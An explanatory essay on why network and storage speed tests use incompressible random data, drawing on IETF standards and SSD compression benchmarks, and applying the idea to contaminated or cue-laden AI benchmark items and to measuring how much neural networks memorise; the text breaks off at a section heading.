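# Incompressible test data and what it teaches about memorised and predictable items in AI benchmarks

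## Why do speed tests send random data?

A speed test measures how fast a network link or a storage drive moves data. The tester sends a known amount of data and divides that amount by the time the transfer takes. The contents of the data can affect the result because some links and drives compress data along the way, and a compressed transfer finishes sooner even though the hardware is no faster. Engineers therefore fill their test transfers with random data, which a compressor cannot usefully shrink.

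People who test artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem that looks much the same. An AI system can score well on questions it has already seen, or on questions with guessable answers, and still lack the ability the testers care about. How much the engineers' remedy can help them depends on why it works in speed tests.

### Capacity, throughput and hidden compression

The capacity of a link is the most information it can carry per second, whatever the data. Its throughput is the amount of data that reaches the user per second. Throughput often falls short of capacity because of a slow server or congestion elsewhere in the network, for example. M-Lab warns in *Introducing ndt7* that the result of its public speed test depends on the user's device, the internet provider, possibly other providers in between, and the server at the far end, so it does not necessarily measure the user's own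 line.

Lossless compression can raise throughput above a connection's capacity. A lossless compressor uses regularities in data to rewrite it in a shorter form, from which the receiver can restore the original exactly. It can replace a million zeros with a brief instruction to write a million zeros, and in English text it can give common letter sequences shorter codes than rare ones. It can't shorten data that has no regularities.

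Suppose a user sends a 100-megabyte file over a link with a capacity of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s). A byte has eight bits, so the file holds 800 megabits and the transfer takes 80 seconds. If a device at one end of the link compresses the file to a quarter of its size and a device at the other end restores it, only 200 megabits cross the link, which takes 20 seconds. The user sees the complete file arrive in 20 seconds and concludes that the link runs at 40 Mbit/s.

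In general, the apparent rate equals the capacity multiplied by the compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size), until the compressor itself becomes the limit. With C for capacity, r for the ratio and K for the fastest rate at which the compressing equipment can handle data:

apparent rate = the smaller of r × C and K

If the compressor in the example could process only 25 Mbit/s of input, the transfer would take 32 seconds and the link would appear to run at 25 Mbit/s, however well the file compressed.

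The 40 Mbit/s is a real throughput for that file, but it is a mistake to read it as the link's capacity or to use it to predict how long a different file will take. It can also lead a tester to rank two links in the wrong order. A 30 Mbit/s link without compression would appear slower than this one in a test with compressible data, but would be three times as fast when both carried data that do not compress. Random data avoid the error because they hold r at 1, so the apparent rate cannot exceed the capacity. The tester does not need to know whether there is a compressor on the path, or how good it is.

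### Standards for network tests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards in numbered documents called RFCs, has addressed this in several places. *Advanced Stream and Sampling Framework for IP Performance Metrics (IPPM)* (RFC 7312; Fabini and Morton, 2014) describes "optimizers" that network operators install to reduce the load from heavy traffic. Some compress data losslessly, while others analyse the files that pass through and may drop parts of them, such as comments. These devices mostly act on web traffic and JPEG images, but they can also affect test packets, and packets filled with plain text are especially easy to compress.

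The remedy in RFC 7312 is to use an incompressible payload, which is the content of a packet without its addresses and other headers. Testers can produce one with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random although a starting number fully determines it. They can also use part of a compressed file, such as a ZIP archive, because compression has already removed most of the regularity that a second compressor would need. Fabini and Morton add that encryption also works against such optimisers. They want testers to report the payload content as a parameter of the measurement, because a result that depends on the payload is hard to repeat without knowing it. Even with a random payload, techniques that compress packet headers or merge several streams can still affect the result.

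The IETF's definition of capacity shows most clearly why speed tests need a rule about payloads. In *Metrics and Methods for One-Way IP Capacity* (RFC 9097), Morton, Geib and Ciavattone define capacity as the number of bits, headers included, that a source can send and a destination correctly receives during a short interval, divided by the length of the interval. The maximum capacity is the highest value over a series of such intervals, by default ten of one second each. This formula doesn't detect compression. If one device compresses the packets and another restores them before they arrive, the destination counts every restored bit. The payload itself therefore has to be hard to compress, and Morton and colleagues recommend the same two sources of incompressible data. Their wording is a little odd, because they recommend these sources for tests that aim to "characterize a possible advantage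 due to compression", while an incompressible payload on its own shows the link without that advantage. Measuring the advantage would require a second run with compressible data.

Morton, Ciavattone and Geib published the matching test protocol, *The UDP Speed Test Protocol (UDPSTP) for One-Way IP Capacity Metric Measurement*, in April 2026 as RFC 9946. It allows a payload of all zeroes, all ones or a pseudorandom sequence, and the client requesting a test can set a flag to ask for the pseudorandom one. This option matters more here than in most protocols because the test data are not encrypted, so a compressor on the path could shrink a payload of zeroes. The designers left out encryption on the grounds that the test data are synthetic and reveal nothing about the user.

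RTR (2024), the Austrian regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, specifies that its public broadband test, the RTR Multithreaded Broadband Test (RMBT), must send only randomly generated data with high entropy, which roughly means data that is as unpredictable as possible. The generator does not have to be good enough for cryptography, but it must effectively prevent compression during the transmission. By default, the test opens three parallel connections and streams data over them for seven seconds in each direction. RTR also encrypts the connection because firewalls are then more likely to let the test through, but by Fabini and Morton's argument, encryption gives some extra protection against compression too. The rule has some reach beyond Austria, since RTR lists tests by other national regulators that build on its own.

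### The SandForce drives

The difference between compressible and incompressible test data became a practical dispute in storage around 2010. A solid-state drive keeps data in flash memory chips, and a controller chip controls where the data is written. The company SandForce made controllers for many brands of drive that compressed all data before writing it. Flash memory wears out after a limited number of rewrites, so a drive that writes less lasts longer. AnandTech, a hardware review site, reported a "write amplification" of 0.5, meaning that the controller wrote half as much data to the flash as the computer had sent. Compression also made the drives faster.

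The drives' inner workings were proprietary, but *Real-Time Data Compression's Impact on SSD Throughput Capability* (Layton, 2011) offered a plausible reconstruction. Data arrive in a buffer, and the controller compresses them in chunks and writes the shorter result. It presumably also stores the original size, so that the drive reports the amount of data the user expects. On reading, the controller restores the original data. None of this is visible from the computer, so such a drive closely resembles the link with a hidden compressor.

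AnandTech's *Random Data Performance* (April 2010) responded to readers who had objected to the site's use of Iometer, a common program for testing drives. Iometer wrote to random locations on the drive, but the data it wrote were not random. The reviewer compressed 522 megabytes of Iometer output with the ZIP tool built into Windows and got a file of 524 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the size. An early build of the next version could write fully random data, and the same tool made a 161-megabyte sample of it slightly larger. On a Corsair Force drive with a SandForce controller, switching to random data cut the speed of sequential writing (writing one long continuous stretch) from 251.7 to 144.4 megabytes per second. The drive had looked very fast, but with random data it was slower at this task than nearly every rival on the market. Read speed fell less, by about a fifth.

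These results also illustrate the second half of the formula. Data that a ZIP tool could shrink a thousandfold made the drive only 1.7 times as fast, so something other than the flash must have set the limit. A second SandForce drive in the same test, the OCZ Agility 2, was no slower with random data than with the normal data in small random writes (46.3 MB/s against 44.2). Its firmware already held it to a much lower speed, so compressible data could not inflate the result.

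Layton varied the compressibility of the test data in steps. His cheap 64-gigabyte drive was rated for writes of up to 270 MB/s. With one-megabyte blocks and ten runs per test, it wrote at about 260 MB/s when 98% of the data was compressible, 128 MB/s at 50% and 97 MB/s at 2%. It therefore came close to its rating only with highly compressible data, which hardly anyone stores. If the controller had eliminated the compressible half of the data in the 50% test, the drive should have written at nearly twice its incompressible speed, or around 190 MB/s. How compressible data is depends partly on the compressor. The drive was probably slower because the controller, as Layton notes, looked for repetition only within small chunks and so missed much of what the test program counted as compressible.

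Manufacturers advertised the higher number. According to Notebookcheck, most of them preferred the test program ATTO because it gave the highest transfer rates. OCZ (2011) used ATTO for the "max write" speed on the product sheet of its Vertex 3 drive, and further down the same table listed results from AS-SSD, a program that writes incompressible data. For the 120-gigabyte model, the sheet gave 500 MB/s with ATTO and 155 MB/s with AS-SSD. TechRadar measured 513 and 292 MB/s when it tested a Vertex 3 with the same two programs. It correctly explained the gap, but still judged OCZ's claims a true reflection of the drive. Intel (2015) was more explicit in the specification of its 530 series, which also compressed data, and gave separate tables for compressible and incompressible performance. The front-page figure of up to 490 MB/s comes from the compressible table.

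| Drive | Source of figures | Write speed, compressible (MB/s) | Write speed, incompressible (MB/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair Force 100 GB | AnandTech | 251.7 | 144.4 | 1.7 |
| Micro Center 64 GB | Layton | about 260 | about 97 | 2.7 |
| OCZ Vertex 3 120 GB | OCZ | 500 | 155 | 3.2 |
| OCZ Vertex 3 240 GB | OCZ | 520 | 280 | 1.9 |
| Intel 530 80 GB | Intel | 480 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Intel 530 240 GB | Intel | 490 | 230 | 2.1 |
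| Intel 530 480 GB | Intel | 490 | 300 | 1.6 |

Besides inflating every result, compressible test data can hide the differences between products. In Intel's rows, the smallest and the largest drive differ threefold in how fast they write incompressible data, but by only about 2% in the compressible test. Compressible data also overstated the benefit of a faster connection. OCZ rated the 120-gigabyte Vertex 3 at 260 MB/s on the older, slower type of connection and at 500 MB/s on the newer one, so a buyer who went by these figures would have expected the upgrade to nearly double the speed of every write. With incompressible data, Tom's Hardware's *Upgrade Advice* reported that drives of this generation wrote at around 240 MB/s on the older connection and gained very little from the newer one.

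In HotHardware's *Intel SSD 520 Series Solid State Drive Review*, only the SandForce-based drives wrote more slowly when the data were incompressible. The Crucial, Samsung and OCZ Octane models, which served as a control, wrote at the same speed however compressible the data were. This is good evidence that compression caused the gap, and that random data are not harder for every drive to write.

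Reviewers gradually changed their practice. The blogger mrb complained that articles which did not say whether the test data were random or constant gave results "that readers cannot interpret". AnandTech began running its write tests twice, and its *Kingston HyperX 3K (240GB) SSD Review* presented the two results as the maximum and minimum performance of a SandForce drive. Not everyone accepted the lower number as the fairer one. SandForce had based its design on the assumption that most of what a desktop computer writes is compressible. Tom's Hardware's *Intel SSD 520 Review* largely agreed, but listed video recording, encryption and work with archives among the exceptions. AnandTech's *Still Resilient After Truly Random Writes* also doubted that fully random data represented what most desktop users would see. Both views were reasonable, because the right figure depends on what the reader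 wants to know. A buyer with a known mix of files wants the throughput for that mix, which some testers estimate by choosing data with a matching compression ratio. The incompressible figure is the one needed to judge what the flash and its controller can sustain regardless of the files.

### Patterned data can also lower a result

In the examples so far, the wrong data made equipment look too fast. *Hash and Stuffing* (RFC 4814; Newman and Player, 2007) describes cases where the content of the test traffic makes equipment look too slow.

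The main example is a network switch with eight internal processors that share the traffic. To choose a processor for each packet, the switch takes the last three binary digits of the sender's address and of the receiver's address and combines them with an exclusive-or, which gives 0 where two digits agree and 1 where they differ. Newman and Player had seen this method in devices from several manufacturers. If the test equipment numbers its ports so that every address ends in 001, the result is always 000. Every packet then goes to the first processor, and the switch can use at most an eighth of its capacity. Random addresses spread the traffic over all eight processors, which makes the full capacity available.

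Randomising only the starting addresses does not help much. If the tester counts upwards from them, the two addresses in each pair rise in step and many combinations never occur. In the worked example, the traffic reaches only three of the eight processors, and from other starting points it reaches even fewer. Every address has to be random. As with compression, the tester does not need to know which method the switch uses, because random addresses spread the load under any reasonable method.

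On some links, sending random data takes slightly more bits than the data contains. These links use protocols that mark the boundary between packets with a pattern containing six 1s in a row. To keep the data from imitating this marker, the sending device inserts a 0 after every five consecutive 1s, and the receiving device removes it, a process called bit-stuffing. In random data, a run of five 1s occurs once every 62 bits on average. (The average wait for a single 1 is 2 bits, and each further 1 in the run adds one to the wait and then doubles it, giving 6, 14, 30 and 62.) The extra bits therefore add about 1.6% to the traffic.

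For a packet with a payload of 1,000 bytes, Newman and Player calculate an overhead of 1.58% with random content, 0.012% with all zeros and 19.47% with all ones. On a link with this overhead, zeros make the result look better even if nothing compresses them, and ones make it look much worse. A tester who ignores the overhead can accidentally overload a device and then blame it for the lost packets. RFC 4814 recommends keeping the random data and reducing the intended load by 1.6%.

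Its recommendation of randomness also has an exception. Some wireless equipment gave poorer results when the random addresses changed between trials, so testers of such equipment should choose one set of addresses, random or not, and reuse it in every trial.

### From links to language models

A language model is a program that has learned which words tend to follow which from a very large body of text, called its training data. It answers questions by producing text piece by piece. A benchmark is a set of items, each of which is a question or task together with its correct answer. Testers give a model all the questions and tasks and usually report the share it gets right. Contamination means that benchmark items, or close equivalents, are in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers that the testers wanted it to work out.

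A benchmark score is like the throughput in a speed test, the number the tester sees, and the ability under test is like capacity. Like a compressible file on a SandForce drive, a memorised or guessable item lets the system deliver the expected output with less of the work the tester intended. Network engineers have a rule against something close to contamination. Morton and colleagues forbid testers to give the algorithm that controls a capacity test the exact capacity it is supposed to confirm, because knowing the correct answer would make a dishonest result possible.

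The comparison between speed tests and AI benchmarks is an analogy that the networking standards do not make. It should hold best when we want to measure a model's capacity, such as how much information it can store. It is harder to apply to an ability, because a link will carry any string of bits, but a question made of random characters gives a model nothing to understand.

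## What makes a test input incompressible, and relative to what?

Whether a device can compress a file depends on both the file and what the device has stored and can compute, so one system may be unable to compress a file that another can reduce to almost nothing. This is a minor complication in speed tests, but it matters a great deal in AI benchmarks because a language model has far more stored material than any compressor on a network path.

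### Entropy and the limit on compression

The standard measure of how far data will compress comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages, each with its own probability. Entropy is the average amount of information in each symbol that a source of messages produces. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and each symbol is independent of the ones before it, the entropy in bits is

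H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A symbol with a probability of 1/8 carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a symbol that is certain to occur carries none.

In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every letter the same length needs two binary digits per letter. The code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 averages 1.75, which equals the entropy, so no code can do better. If all four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four letters, and no code could improve on the two-digit one.

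The source coding theorem turns this into a limit on transmission. A link with a capacity of C bits per second can carry symbols from a source with an entropy of H bits per symbol at a rate as close as we like to C/H symbols per second, but no faster. This limits how much hidden compression can help. Data with 2 bits of entropy per byte can shrink to a quarter of their size at best, while random data carry the full 8 bits per byte and can't be compressed.

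Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, ignoring structure longer than about eight letters. One way to check this was to delete letters from a passage and ask a person to restore them. If the person succeeds with half the letters gone, more than half of the text was predictable.

### The shortest description of a single file

Entropy is a property of a source, so we can't use it to tell a good test file from a bad one. A perfect random generator is just as likely to produce a million zeros as any other particular million-digit string, but the zeros would be a poor choice for a speed test.

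The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual string is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s, which a one-line loop can print. A short program can also print the digits of π, even though they look random. If a string has no pattern at all, the program has to contain the string itself, so the complexity is about equal to the string's length. The entropy of a source is roughly the expected Kolmogorov complexity of the strings it produces.

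Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a 100-megabyte file, but for a short string it can be larger than everything else that contributes to the complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore consider an exact figure for a single string not very meaningful.

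A more serious problem is that no program can compute the complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a billion bits. That short program would need little more than the number one billion written into it, so it would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Ordinary compressors such as gzip only give an upper bound on complexity. They can show that a file is compressible but not that it is incompressible, because a better program might shorten a file that gzip can't.

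A tester therefore can't certify a file as incompressible by examining it. The assurance comes from how the file was made, together with a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 possible descriptions with fewer than n − k bits. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the n-bit strings has a description more than k bits shorter than itself.

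The chance of saving more than ten bytes (k = 80) is below one in a trillion trillion, however long the file is. This holds for any lossless compressor whose design and contents do not depend on the file the tester is about to draw, so testers do not need to know what equipment is on the path. AnandTech's random sample grew slightly in the ZIP tool because a compressor that shortens some files has to lengthen others.

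### Why pseudorandom data works

The counting argument does not cover the data that most testers send. Fabini and Morton recommend a pseudorandom generator, whose output has a very short description consisting of the program and its starting number, or seed. A generator with a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different 100-megabyte files, a tiny fraction of all possible files of that size. Such a file has very low entropy and Kolmogorov complexity.

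Pseudorandom data still works as incompressible test data because a compressor cannot find its short description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with time-bounded entropy, the average code length of the data under the best model that runs within a given time limit. The paper proves that when a cryptographically secure generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits, the output has a time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c for an observer whose computing time is polynomial in the seed length. Here ε is negligibly small and c is a constant. The Shannon entropy of the same output is k.

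No fast compressor can regularly shorten the output of a cryptographic generator. Truly random data almost never shrink, so such a compressor would distinguish the output from random data, and a cryptographic generator is defined as one for which no fast method can do this. No one has proved that such generators exist, since they depend on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but modern cryptography relies on them.

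Speed tests need much less, because the compressors in drives and network equipment mostly look for repeated strings and common symbols, which even an ordinary generator avoids. RTR therefore does not require cryptographic quality. Shannon had already made a similar allowance for the digits of π. In principle they need no channel, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute them. Where that is impractical, an engineer can treat them as random and build a system able to send any digits.

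For testing, data are incompressible if the system under test could not use any noticeably shorter description of them. Layton's drive was a mild example of a system that could not use a shorter description, because it missed repetition outside small chunks.

### Data the system already holds

A system can use what it has stored. The conditional complexity of x given y, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is unrelated to x, K(x|y) is about the same as K(x). If y contains a copy of x, K(x|y) is close to zero, because the program only needs the copy's location.

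Some network equipment exploits this through deduplication, storing earlier traffic so that it doesn't have to send the same data again. Spring and Wetherall built an early system that did this for any type of traffic, described in *A Protocol-Independent Technique for Eliminating Redundant Network Traffic*. By the time of *Redundancy in Network Traffic* (Anand, Muthukrishnan and colleagues, 2009), many vendors were selling such devices to companies and internet providers to raise effective bandwidth. *Enhancing Redundant Network Traffic Elimination* (Halepovic, Williamson and Ghaderi) sets out to improve a version in which caches at both ends of a link hold chunks of past data. When a chunk comes up again, the sender can transmit a short reference, and the receiver looks up the chunk in its own cache.

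Suppose a tester sends a random 100-megabyte file over a 10 Mbit/s link with such a pair of caches. The first transfer takes 80 seconds because the data are random and new. If the tester sends the same file again and a 10-byte reference replaces each 1,000-byte chunk, only one megabyte crosses the link. The transfer then takes 0.8 seconds, and the link appears to run at 1,000 Mbit/s.

The file is as random as it was the first time, and gzip would still fail to shorten it. But the file's complexity given the contents of the caches has dropped to almost zero. Gzip could not shorten even two copies of the file in a row, because it refers back over at most 32 kilobytes. Drawing a new random file for every test removes the advantage of caching. The counting argument then applies again, because nothing in the caches depends on the new file. Such data are conditionally incompressible, meaning that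 they have no short description even for a system that already holds the earlier data.

### Prediction loss as a code length

A language model does not store its training data in neat chunks, so we need another way to say how many bits a text costs it. What the model provides is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how a method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file:

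1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Keep the part that belongs to the token that actually comes first, and divide it in the same way for the second token.
3. Continue to the end of the text. The width of the remaining interval is the product of all the probabilities, which is the probability P that the model gives to the whole text.
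4. Send a number that picks out this interval. This takes about log₂(1/P) binary digits.

A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit to the message, and one with probability 1/1000 adds about ten.

The quantity that developers minimise when they train a language model, the loss, is the average of log₂(1/p) over the tokens of the training text, apart from the choice of logarithm. The loss is therefore a code length. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale:

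perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

A model that needs 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia. Gzip reduced it to 32.3% of its original size, and Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from Google DeepMind, reduced it to 8.3%. On random data, Chinchilla did no better than the other compressors, and its output was 100.8% of the original size. Some small models they had trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the random data, because they kept assigning low probabilities to the bytes that came next.

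These percentages leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla 70B takes up about 140 times as much space as the text it compressed. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a strict accounting would include the model's parameters, since nobody can restore the text without them. That objection is right for a compressor, but in a benchmark the parameters come with the model, so the relevant measure is the compressed size of the text given those parameters. Measured this way, a small size does not show why the text compressed well. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage over gzip may come from articles it had partly memorised rather than from a better model of English.

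### A condition for benchmark items

Neither the networking standards nor the theory above defines an incompressible benchmark item. The following condition is an adaptation, proposed here, and not a published result. It measures cost by predicted probabilities, as in the previous section, because most answers are too short for Kolmogorov complexity to say much about them. An item suits a test of some ability if:

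1. given the question, the answer costs many bits to a system that lacks the ability;
2. it still costs such a system many bits if the system can also look things up in the training data of the model under test;
3. it costs almost nothing to a system that has the ability.

The answer to the test item 4,817 × 362 is 1,743,754. There are nine million seven-digit numbers, so someone who knows only the answer's length needs another log₂ 9,000,000, or about 23, bits of information to identify it. Someone who can multiply the two numbers needs no more information, and neither does someone who remembers the answer from a worksheet. A tester who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the person multiplied or remembered.

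| What the person knows or does | Answers still possible | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the answer has seven digits | 9,000,000 | 23.1 |
| Also multiplies the last digits (7 × 2 = 14, so the answer ends in 4) | 900,000 | 19.8 |
| Also rounds both factors down and up (the answer lies between 1,728,000 and 1,813,000) | about 8,500 | 13.1 |
| Multiplies in full | 1 | 0 |
| Recalls the item | 1 | 0 |

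The format of the question changes these figures. If the test offers four possible answers, the right one takes at most 2 bits to specify, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If only the right answer ends in 4, the last digits of the numbers being multiplied are enough to identify it, and the item no longer tests long multiplication.

The conditions refer to limited systems for the same reason that pseudorandom data work. Given a multiplication question, the answer has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program for multiplication is short. The same is true of any question that a short program can solve. But to a system without the ability, the answer is much like the output of a pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed, because it is fully determined but the system can't work it out.

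In the second condition, looking something up has to mean finding the item or a close equivalent, not learning from the data. Training data usually contain explanations of multiplication too, and a model that has learned the method from them has the ability we want to test. An exact copy of the item clearly counts as something to look up. It is less clear whether 4,817 × 361 counts, since the model could get from there to the answer with a single addition. A tester has to decide whether doing that addition is part of the ability being tested.

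The third condition rules out noise. "Which seven-digit number did I just draw at random?" meets the first two conditions, but no ability helps a test-taker answer it. An item whose answer key is wrong has the same defect.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalises the idea that information depends on who receives it. It starts with the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. But they are useless to anyone who can't break the code.

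Xu and colleagues therefore specify a set V of prediction rules that the receiver is able to use. They compare the lowest average code length that any rule in V achieves for the answer Y without the input X to the lowest it achieves with the input:

usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as Shannon's information. With a smaller V, processing data can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does, although it can never increase Shannon's information. In the multiplication example, the question provides about 23 usable bits to someone who multiplies, about 10 to someone who only rounds and checks the last digit, and none to someone who can do neither.

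Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, applied this to benchmarks. They call a dataset difficult for a type of model if it contains little information that the model can use. To measure single items, they train one copy of the model on the questions and answers, and a second copy on the answers with blank questions. The usable information in an item is log₂ of the probability that the first copy gives to the correct answer, minus log₂ of the probability that the second copy gives to it. It is negative if the correct answer gets a higher probability from the copy that doesn't see the question. In a test of whether sentences were grammatical, they judged some of the items with the lowest values to be mislabelled.

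The method can also measure how much information a cue gives about the answer. In the SNLI benchmark, each item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three equally likely answers, an item can provide at most 1.58 bits of information about the correct one. BERT, an early language model, obtained between 1.06 and 1.31 bits per item on average from both sentences, depending on the correct answer. It obtained 0.55 to 0.59 bits from the second sentence alone and practically none from the first alone, so the second sentences evidently contained hints about the answer.

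Usable information does not separate ability from recall, because both raise the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues deal with this by measuring it on items held out of training. A tester who doesn't know what a commercial model was trained on cannot do that with any confidence.

A conditional version would help in principle. Ethayarajh and colleagues used one to measure how much information a list of 50 potentially offensive words carried about the labels in a hate speech dataset. The words carried 0.490 bits, and 0.482 of these remained after allowing for whether the text was positive or negative in tone. The same calculation would come close to the second condition above if a model's training data replaced tone. But the estimate requires giving the model the known material together with the question, which is feasible for one word about tone but not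 for a training set, so testers have to rely on less direct evidence.

### Memorised items, redundant items and answer cues

Benchmark items can be compressible in three ways, which differ in where the short description comes from.

A memorised item fails the second condition because the model recalls the answer from its training data, much as a cache restores a file that crossed the link earlier. The item may still be as hard as its author intended for every model that did not train on it, so inspecting the item won't reveal the problem.

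An answer cue is in the item itself. It may be a word in the question that hints at the answer, as in SNLI, or a set of options in which only one has the right last digit. The closest parallel on a network is a compressor that uses the common letter sequences of English and needs no earlier copy of the text. An item with a strong cue fails the first condition even if it is newly written.

Redundant items are compressible given the other items in the same test. Here, whether models get the items right matters more than the answers themselves. Suppose half of all models get 4,817 × 362 right, so the result carries one bit of information about a model. Shannon showed that the entropy of two events together is the entropy of the first plus the entropy of the second when the first is known. If the test also contains 362 × 4,817, nearly every model will get both right or both wrong, so the second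 result adds almost no information. Each item can still meet all three conditions, because redundancy is only visible across the whole test. Redundancy doesn't necessarily raise a score, but it means the score rests on fewer independent observations than there are items.

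## How do random inputs measure what a neural network can store or read?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The amount of training data these parameters can store is a capacity in nearly the same sense as the capacity of a link, and researchers measure it in nearly the same way, with random data. Random inputs can also show how much a network takes in from an image or a long text, but those results are harder to interpret because a network trained on ordinary language may handle random text badly for more than one reason.

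### Bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the storage capacity of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Ordinary text would have made this hard to measure, because a model that assigns a high probability to a sentence from its training data may have stored the sentence or learned enough English to predict it. They distinguish "unintended memorization", which is what a model retains about a particular dataset, from generalisation, which is what it learns about the process that produced the data.

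Random data leave nothing to generalise. A model that has seen a thousand random sequences can predict the next one no better than before, so any saving on its training sequences must come from storage. The measurement goes like this:

1. Draw N sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits.
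2. Train a new model on these sequences for a million steps.
3. Use the probabilities that the trained model gives to the tokens to calculate how many bits it would need to encode the whole dataset.
4. Subtract this code length from the 704 × N bits that the dataset contains. The difference is the amount the model has stored.
5. Repeat with larger datasets. The highest amount stored is the estimate of the model's capacity.

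When the dataset is small, the model stores all of it. As the dataset grows, the amount stored rises until it reaches a plateau. Morris and colleagues found that this plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter.

A model with 8 million parameters could therefore store about 8,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 million bits (3.6 megabytes), or the content of about 41,000 random sequences. The table shows the expected results of an ideal run of the experiment for a model of this size.

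| Sequences | Information in the dataset (million bits) | Stored by the model (million bits) | Bits still needed per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 70.4 | 28.8 | 416 |
| 200,000 | 140.8 | 28.8 | 560 |

Each parameter was a 16-bit number, so the 8 million parameters take up 16 megabytes, more than four times the size of the random data they can store. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits stored per parameter. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, the 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

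Morris and colleagues checked the estimate by varying the sequence length and vocabulary size while keeping the number of sequences fixed. They predicted that a model would store the whole dataset or its full capacity, whichever was smaller, and the predictions were off by less than 2% on average. The estimate is a lower bound, because training may not find the best parameter values. One model stored less after training on the two largest datasets than on smaller ones, and Morris and colleagues expected that more training would close the gap.

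They also ran the experiment on ordinary web text. To separate storage from prediction, they needed a second, better-trained model to estimate how predictable each text was, and the result depended on which model they chose. Random data avoid this problem because the tester knows their information content exactly. In a model trained mostly on English text, 17 of the 20 most strongly memorised sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. To a model that has learned little of those languages, such text is nearly as unpredictable as random tokens, so it takes up more storage.

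### Why other studies report lower figures

Morris and colleagues compare their result with Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which was based on how well models learned synthetic facts. Counting facts leaves out whatever else the parameters must store for the model to express them, so a lower figure is unsurprising. Early research on single-layer networks, which are much simpler, also found a maximum of 2 bits per parameter.

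Song and Ye's *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026) reports a still lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval from 0.766 to 0.825. Song and Ye were studying grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. Their main task was arithmetic with remainders. To measure how much their networks could memorise, they followed the method of Morris and colleagues and trained the networks on random questions with random answers.

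Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- **What counts as stored.** Each question consisted of four random tokens, and the answer was one of 115 tokens, which is worth 6.8 bits. The network had to tell the questions apart but got credit only for the answers. In the other experiment, all 704 bits of a sequence counted.
- **How the networks learned.** Song and Ye used strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. Both are standard ways to discourage memorisation.
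- **Size.** Their networks had between about 5,600 and 20,700 parameters, while the smallest one that Morris and colleagues tested had 80,000.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because that 80,000-parameter network stored more per parameter than most of the larger ones. Precision doesn't explain it either. Song and Ye used 32-bit numbers, for which the comparable average is 3.83, so the real gap is nearly fivefold. My best guess is that the training method and the scoring explain it, but neither team varied these one at a time.

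Song and Ye describe their figure as the storage achieved under one training set-up, not as an upper limit for the architecture. A neural network has no single capacity fixed by its hardware, as a data link does, so both results can be right.

The disagreement hardly matters for benchmarks, because the answers to 10,000 four-option questions contain at most 20,000 bits, which would fit into about 25,000 parameters even at the lower rate. A network also has to recognise the questions, but models with billions of parameters have ample capacity for that. This capacity doesn't show that a model has memorised the answers, however. In the arithmetic task, Song and Ye found that networks with capacity well above the dataset's size often learned the general rule straight away.

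### Prose and random words in a single vector

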